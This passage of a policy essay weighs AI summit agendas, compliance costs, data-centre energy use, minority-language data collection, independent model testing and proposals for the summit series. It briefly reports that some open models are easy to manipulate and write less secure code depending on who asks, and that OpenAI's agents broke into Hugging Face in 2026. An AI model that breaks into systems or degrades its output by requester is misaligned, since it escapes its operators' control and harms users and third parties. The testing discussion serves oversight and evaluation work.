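| American level | 2,070 TWh | 830 million tonnes | 1,900 million tonnes |

China's level would use about 0.3% of the world's electricity, so the conflict with climate goals is small. The American level would use more than four times as much electricity as all data centres did in 2025. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the contrast would remain.

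The conflict can be much worse within one country. Matching China's level for 50 million people would take 0.8 TWh a year, or a constant 90 megawatts. That is 8% of the supply in a country that generates 10 TWh a year. A grid with unused hydroelectric or geothermal capacity could provide this with few emissions. On a grid with frequent blackouts, data centres would take power from homes and clinics or run on diesel generators. Even on a mostly renewable grid, the extra power may come from oil.

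A government could instead rent data centre space in a neighbouring country with spare clean power, but it would give up some control. If a local data centre only took over work from a foreign one, total electricity use would hardly change, though emissions might.

### Do safety rules favour the largest firms?

Much of the cost of complying with safety rules is the same for small and large firms, since both have to test their models, write reports and hire specialists. A hypothetical cost of $5 million a year would be 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $50 million, 1% at $500 million and 0.05% at $10 billion. Contradictory national rules, which the Panel says already exist, make this worse, because a firm may have to pay for several sets of tests.

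Size thresholds such as California's spare small firms this cost, but size is a poor measure of danger. ChinaTalk reported that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The state's law would therefore not cover the open models that did best in the government cyber tests. The EU's lower threshold would cover the largest Chinese models, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations.

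Other ways to decide which models the rules cover also have problems. A developer can avoid a threshold of two trillion parameters by designing a model slightly below it. Rankings disagree with each other, and a fairly weak model could fall under the rules because it places in the top ten for one narrow skill.

A better approach would be to run a cheap first test for dangerous capabilities and impose the full duties only on models that score high. Small firms would pay almost nothing if a public institute ran the test. Amodei says recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models entirely, which would have much the same effect as long as someone measures capability instead of inferring it from size.

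Restrictions on open weights probably affect market concentration more than paperwork costs do. Any company with servers can offer an open model, and the Manhattan Institute notes that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Cooperation between the leading developers could also weaken competition, even if its purpose is safety. The Manhattan Institute would therefore require them to publish open models in exchange for permission to cooperate.

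### Recording a language without exposing its speakers

Poor translation can be dangerous. The Panel reports that a machine translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. More text and speech data would help prevent such mistakes, but somebody has to collect it from real people.

In a language with a few thousand speakers, neighbours may recognise a recorded voice even if the speaker's name has been removed. Someone who agreed to help build a farming assistant has not necessarily agreed to voice cloning or police surveillance. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, deleting a recording from the dataset does not remove what the model learned from it. Speakers therefore need to know about the worst plausible uses before they agree.

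Governments also have an interest in translation tools, because software that translates a doctor's instructions can help the police monitor a minority. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China's draft rules would restrict exports of some translation systems for languages spoken in China. ChinaTalk classifies the rules on minority languages as mainly about state security. As a result, Mongolian and Kazakh speakers in other countries could lose useful tools.

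Collectors can avoid much of the conflict by paying people to read prepared sentences or talk about harmless subjects, and by asking their permission again before any new use. This costs more, and prepared sentences are less like everyday speech. But for a medical translator, carefully chosen sentences about symptoms and drugs may be more useful than a large collection of private conversations.

### Measures that serve several aims

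Small, specialised models use less electricity and run on cheaper hardware, so they help both poorer countries and the environment. There is fairly good evidence that they can be useful. The Panel finds measurable gains from specialised AI in health, education and agriculture where the necessary staff and infrastructure exist. It also considers such systems easier to govern in risky settings because a diagnostic tool, for example, fits existing medical rules. There is no comparable evidence that they reduce total electricity use, and people may offset the savings by using more AI. Small models are also not always safe. The Panel reports that people can fine-tune even small open models to be as persuasive as frontier ones.

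Testing models in many languages helps with both safety and inequality. It finds faults well, as the Tigrinya example illustrates. But it is doubtful that it leads to repairs, since recent studies cited by the Panel indicate that the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing. Tests would probably achieve more if large customers, such as health ministries, refused to buy models that failed.

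Independent testers outside the leading countries could give those customers results that don't come from the developer. Independent tests have already found that Chinese open models are far easier to manipulate than American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute, and that several write less secure code depending on who is asking. An institute in Nairobi could test open weights without the developer's permission. Running the tests can be cheap. By AISI's estimate, one long attack simulation cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model. Building the simulations and retaining specialists costs far more, so a shared regional institute makes more sense than one in every country. The British and American experience is evidence that testing produces knowledge, but not that it stops a dangerous release. For example, AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only after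 Moonshot had published the weights.

Disclosure by developers could help with all four concerns, since outsiders lack figures on dangerous capabilities, use in different countries, training data and electricity consumption. CBS News reported, for instance, that Anthropic had disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Only Anthropic could have known this, because it monitors the use of a closed model.

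There is much less evidence that disclosure changes what companies do. The Panel counts more than 40 types of AI governance instruments and finds that they rarely include ways to measure their real-world effects. Governments could start to fill this gap by recording what developers do before a disclosure rule takes effect and comparing it with what they do afterwards.

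## Does a wider agenda weaken action on catastrophic risk?

The four concerns may also compete for attention, and critics have complained about this from opposite sides. Two days before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and several trade union federations, sent an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the summit a "missed opportunity" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They said it focused on remote existential risks while algorithms were already getting people fired or unfairly profiled for loans. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules.

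Dario Amodei of Anthropic later used the same phrase about Paris, for nearly the opposite reason. Davies (2025) reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, thought the Paris declaration failed to address security threats. Some who share this disappointment blame the newer subjects for pushing catastrophic risk aside.

Both complaints depend on the same three premises:

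| Premise | "Extinction distracts from present harms" | "The wider agenda sidelines catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is limited | The public and politicians can follow only a few AI problems | A summit has a few days and one declaration |
| One concern takes it from another | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias or jobs | Sessions on access and energy replace sessions on safety |
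| Less attention means less action | Governments neglect discrimination and surveillance | Governments stop testing models and agreeing on limits |

### Whose attention is limited?

A larger summit can discuss more subjects at the same time, so organisers can add a session on energy without cancelling one on biological weapons. According to Brookings, Bletchley had about 100 participants, Paris more than 1,000 and New Delhi a recorded 600,000.

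Political leaders' time is much scarcer, and so is space in a declaration that every government has to accept. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that when so many countries draft a text, they often end up with a very weak statement or even platitudes. The premise that attention is limited is therefore more convincing for leaders and negotiators than for the public.

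### Do headlines about extinction make people forget other harms?

The best evidence on public attention is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

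Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study used all three ratings.

| Effect of reading about existential threats | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
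| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

(Here "n.s." means not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses.)

Only the drop of 0.42 points supports the complaint about distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

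The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or jobs, but much weaker evidence about diplomats. Participants could give every harm the top rating, whereas a minister with time for three subjects has to drop the fourth. Diplomats also follow their governments' instructions, and months of lobbying may affect a government differently from five headlines. The article doesn't address the opposite complaint, that present harms distract from extinction.

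### What people choose when they have to choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between messages about AI. They tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw four random messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling of the four.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last.

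The researchers are campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously but want campaigns to concentrate on everyday harms, which is the strategy their test supports. They tested only three messages per theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. People who find a message compelling also may not act on it. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter.

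Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that extinction distracts the public. Extinction came last when people compared it directly with themes such as jobs, so it is unlikely to be what stops them thinking about jobs. The test also gives little support to the newer summit agenda, since inequality did badly too and the environment was not among the themes. Weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality, so people may care about catastrophic risk when they can picture it.

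Many people seem to worry about both losing control of AI and losing jobs to it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which around 60% were concerned about loss of control, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans feared that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. But in their own survey of five Western countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. These polls predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions. In July 2026, experts at a discussion summarised by Brookings still said job losses were the main worry in Western countries.

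Concern about one harm can also help with another. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophic risk. They admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do almost nothing about a model that helps design a virus.

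### What took the place of catastrophic risk?

Most campaigners against present harms did not think they had gained when the French hosts dropped catastrophic risk, which suggests that the two topics do not compete only with each other. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the Paris declaration did not adequately address real-world harms, and that the summit should have spent more time on poorer countries' access to compute. A contributor to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* thought the summit had missed the chance to address global inequality. Yoshua Bengio complained that it had missed the chance to take major risks seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

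Environmental campaigners had more reason to be pleased. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp wrote for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that the debate about AI's own sustainability had reached international politics and would remain there.

Catastrophic risk lost its place at the summits mostly to trade and investment. Sacha Alanoca and Chinasa Okolo, in a Brookings commentary on the New Delhi summit, described a continued move from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. They also criticised the organisers for leaving civil society out of the main discussions on the day the technology chiefs attended. Nadesalingam reports in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that about 150 academics came, far fewer than the many hundreds of people from industry.

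In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried that the number of subjects meant "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He suggested that a summit with seven themes should push one of them, or perhaps two. Abhishek Singh, one of the Indian organisers, replied that the agenda was "quite wide and comprehensive" and still included the safety of frontier models. He also said that the conversation had moved on because "the worst has not come true".

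Singh's last remark suggests a different explanation from Miailhe's, that a host who considers a catastrophe unlikely will give it little time even on a short agenda. The Seoul summit's wider agenda did not crowd out catastrophic risk, which is also evidence against the idea that adding subjects is enough to displace it. A wide agenda probably makes it easier to drop a subject without attracting much attention, but only a host who already wants to drop it will do so.

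Some people welcomed the change. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) called existential risk a distraction from real dangers such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. But MacCarthy also praised the American and British safety institutes for examining such dangers in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Governments had announced those institutes at Bletchley, the summit most associated with existential risk. In this case, fear of the largest harm helped get work on smaller ones funded, although the tests did little for people denied loans by an algorithm.

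### Did safety work stop or move?

Much of it carried on elsewhere. Besides the new laws in the EU and American states, Brookings lists several steps from the first half of 2026:

- In May, the American institute announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release.
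- Later that month, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met the heads of several AI companies in Évian. Their talks on AI covered the sharing of information about incidents.

National testing therefore did not depend on the summits' attention, while joint work suffered more. The companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, but the Paris programme included no follow-up with them, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The New Delhi declaration set no new deadline for reducing catastrophic risk.

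The other forums where governments discuss frontier models also have different members. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the network of safety institutes, but at Bletchley it endorsed the same warning about catastrophic harm as the United States. Both countries took part in the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, though the American government sent only a senior adviser. International cooperation has suffered, but we can't blame all of the damage on the wider agenda, because a government that rejects global governance would have been a difficult partner even at a summit devoted entirely to safety.

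The opposite complaint, that talk of extinction was holding back action on present harms, also looks weak. If it were true, such action should have become easier once catastrophic risk left the declarations in 2025. Yet in 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which cover uses such as hiring and lending. One delay proves little, but it suggests that governments had other reasons for not acting.

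### Will poorer countries accept rules they did not shape?

Some people argue that safety rules will work worldwide only if the agenda is wider. Before Bletchley, GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* noted that many early talks took place in forums such as the G7 and the OECD, which excluded poorer countries. Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI safety still did not adequately include the expertise and realities of the Global South. A government that mainly wants access to AI has little reason to adopt rules about frontier models built elsewhere if nobody listens to its concerns.

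Safety can also serve poorer countries' own aims. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* argues that investing in the safety of earlier technologies has brought these countries development gains. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council gives the example of a farming assistant that is accurate on average but fails in extreme weather. A smallholder who trusts a confident but wrong forecast could lose far more than one given a cautious forecast. But better forecasts won't contain a dangerous frontier model, so this kind of safety work overlaps only partly with work on catastrophic risk.

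Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that everyone needs to take part. She asked Transformer why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country far behind in AI development. She is probably right about rules for training frontier models, because so few countries have a developer that can train one. Rules about chips, data centres or open-weight models need many more participants, since a single country that ignores them could offer a way around them.

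The hosts of the New Delhi summit put access to AI first but asked for no safety rules in exchange, so the summit did not test whether poorer countries would accept such rules in return for having their concerns heard. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more useful precedent. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, attribute its success partly to its clearly defined scope. Its members also agreed in 1990 on a fund to help poorer countries pay for the phase-out, and China and India joined within two years. By contrast, the AI summits have so far added many subjects but little money for poorer countries.

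### Splitting the summit in two

Just before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues proposed that each summit have two tracks. In one, a core group of governments would negotiate about the most advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part, perhaps as observers. In the other, many more countries would discuss how AI can serve the public, on an agenda chosen by the host. Negotiators could then work on risk thresholds without having to agree on skills and energy.

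Velasco and colleagues suggest a core group of 15 countries and the EU. It includes China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but no country in Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the Bletchley text. The group would also choose future hosts. Velasco and colleagues concede that selective membership could look elitist. Excluded governments would see it as confirming their complaint that others decide for them. The group could reduce this problem by showing its drafts to everyone and answering comments before it adopts anything.

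Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh would separate the subjects completely. In his commentary for RUSI, he called it a mistake to steer the summits back towards extreme risk while keeping all the other themes, because this would increase tensions between the communities involved and weaken the results for all of them. He also expected the United States to accept a narrow process on security more easily. The June 2026 scheme for voluntary early access to models gives that expectation some support, though the United States set it up on its own terms and without other countries. A separate process could also fail to attract the presidents and prime ministers who come to summits partly to announce investments.

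### A permanent secretariat

At present each host sets its own agenda and can ignore what earlier summits promised. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues propose a small permanent team that would work with each host's own staff. The previous, current and next hosts would also agree on a shared plan. They prefer this to a fully independent secretariat, which would need negotiations over its funding and powers. It would also have to be based at an institution everyone trusts, and the OECD, for example, does not include China.

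More structure could make the summits less attractive to hosts. Leaders put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it, and the memo acknowledges that they might lose interest in a standard format. A secretariat also cannot make a host keep a promise. France had endorsed the plan for risk thresholds in Seoul, but the subject still dropped off the agenda in Paris, and better records would hardly have prevented that.

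In their July 2026 follow-up, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues found that the series still relied on informal arrangements and agendas set by the host. There has been some progress, since the hosts are now known until 2028, roughly as far ahead as the original memo proposed. Switzerland also hopes to establish stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, but has not explained what these would be.

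Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, is already taking on part of a secretariat's job. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, it promises to track what became of the commitments made at the summits. Tracking them is cheap and needs no treaty, but governments do not have to answer the organisation's questions, and it would have to be as strict with its own members as with everyone else.

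### Smaller meetings between the large ones

Both Oxford Martin papers also recommend technical meetings between the annual summits. Such meetings could have been useful in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The New Delhi summit had taken place a few months earlier and Geneva was about a year away, so governments had no meeting in the series at which to discuss the incident promptly.

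Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) presents small meetings as more promising than the summits. It recommends that experts and regional groups develop solutions first and bring them to larger gatherings once they have won some trust. Countries with a reputation for building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland, could promote these solutions. Scientists from rival countries may also find it easier to agree when national prestige is not at stake. But Chatham House warns that small meetings can reproduce the same imbalances of power, and that many international efforts will fail without American and Chinese support. Governments would also still have to adopt any rules that experts draft, such as one for reporting incidents.

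The UN has the opposite problem. Its Global Dialogue is open to every country, which gives it legitimacy but makes agreement harder, according to the New York University Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The centre therefore thinks the work between sessions will decide whether the next one, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, can produce any common understanding. That work may not have much time to produce results because, as participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out, the General Assembly has so far authorised no session after that one.

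One governance expert told Transformer that the most important thing about the New Delhi summit was that it took place, because governments would be grateful for an existing forum if something went badly wrong. That is a good reason to continue even a disappointing series, but after a serious incident governments would also need officials who know the subject and have worked with their foreign counterparts. A summit that no longer discusses catastrophic risk gives officials little of that experience, while regular technical meetings could provide it at low cost.
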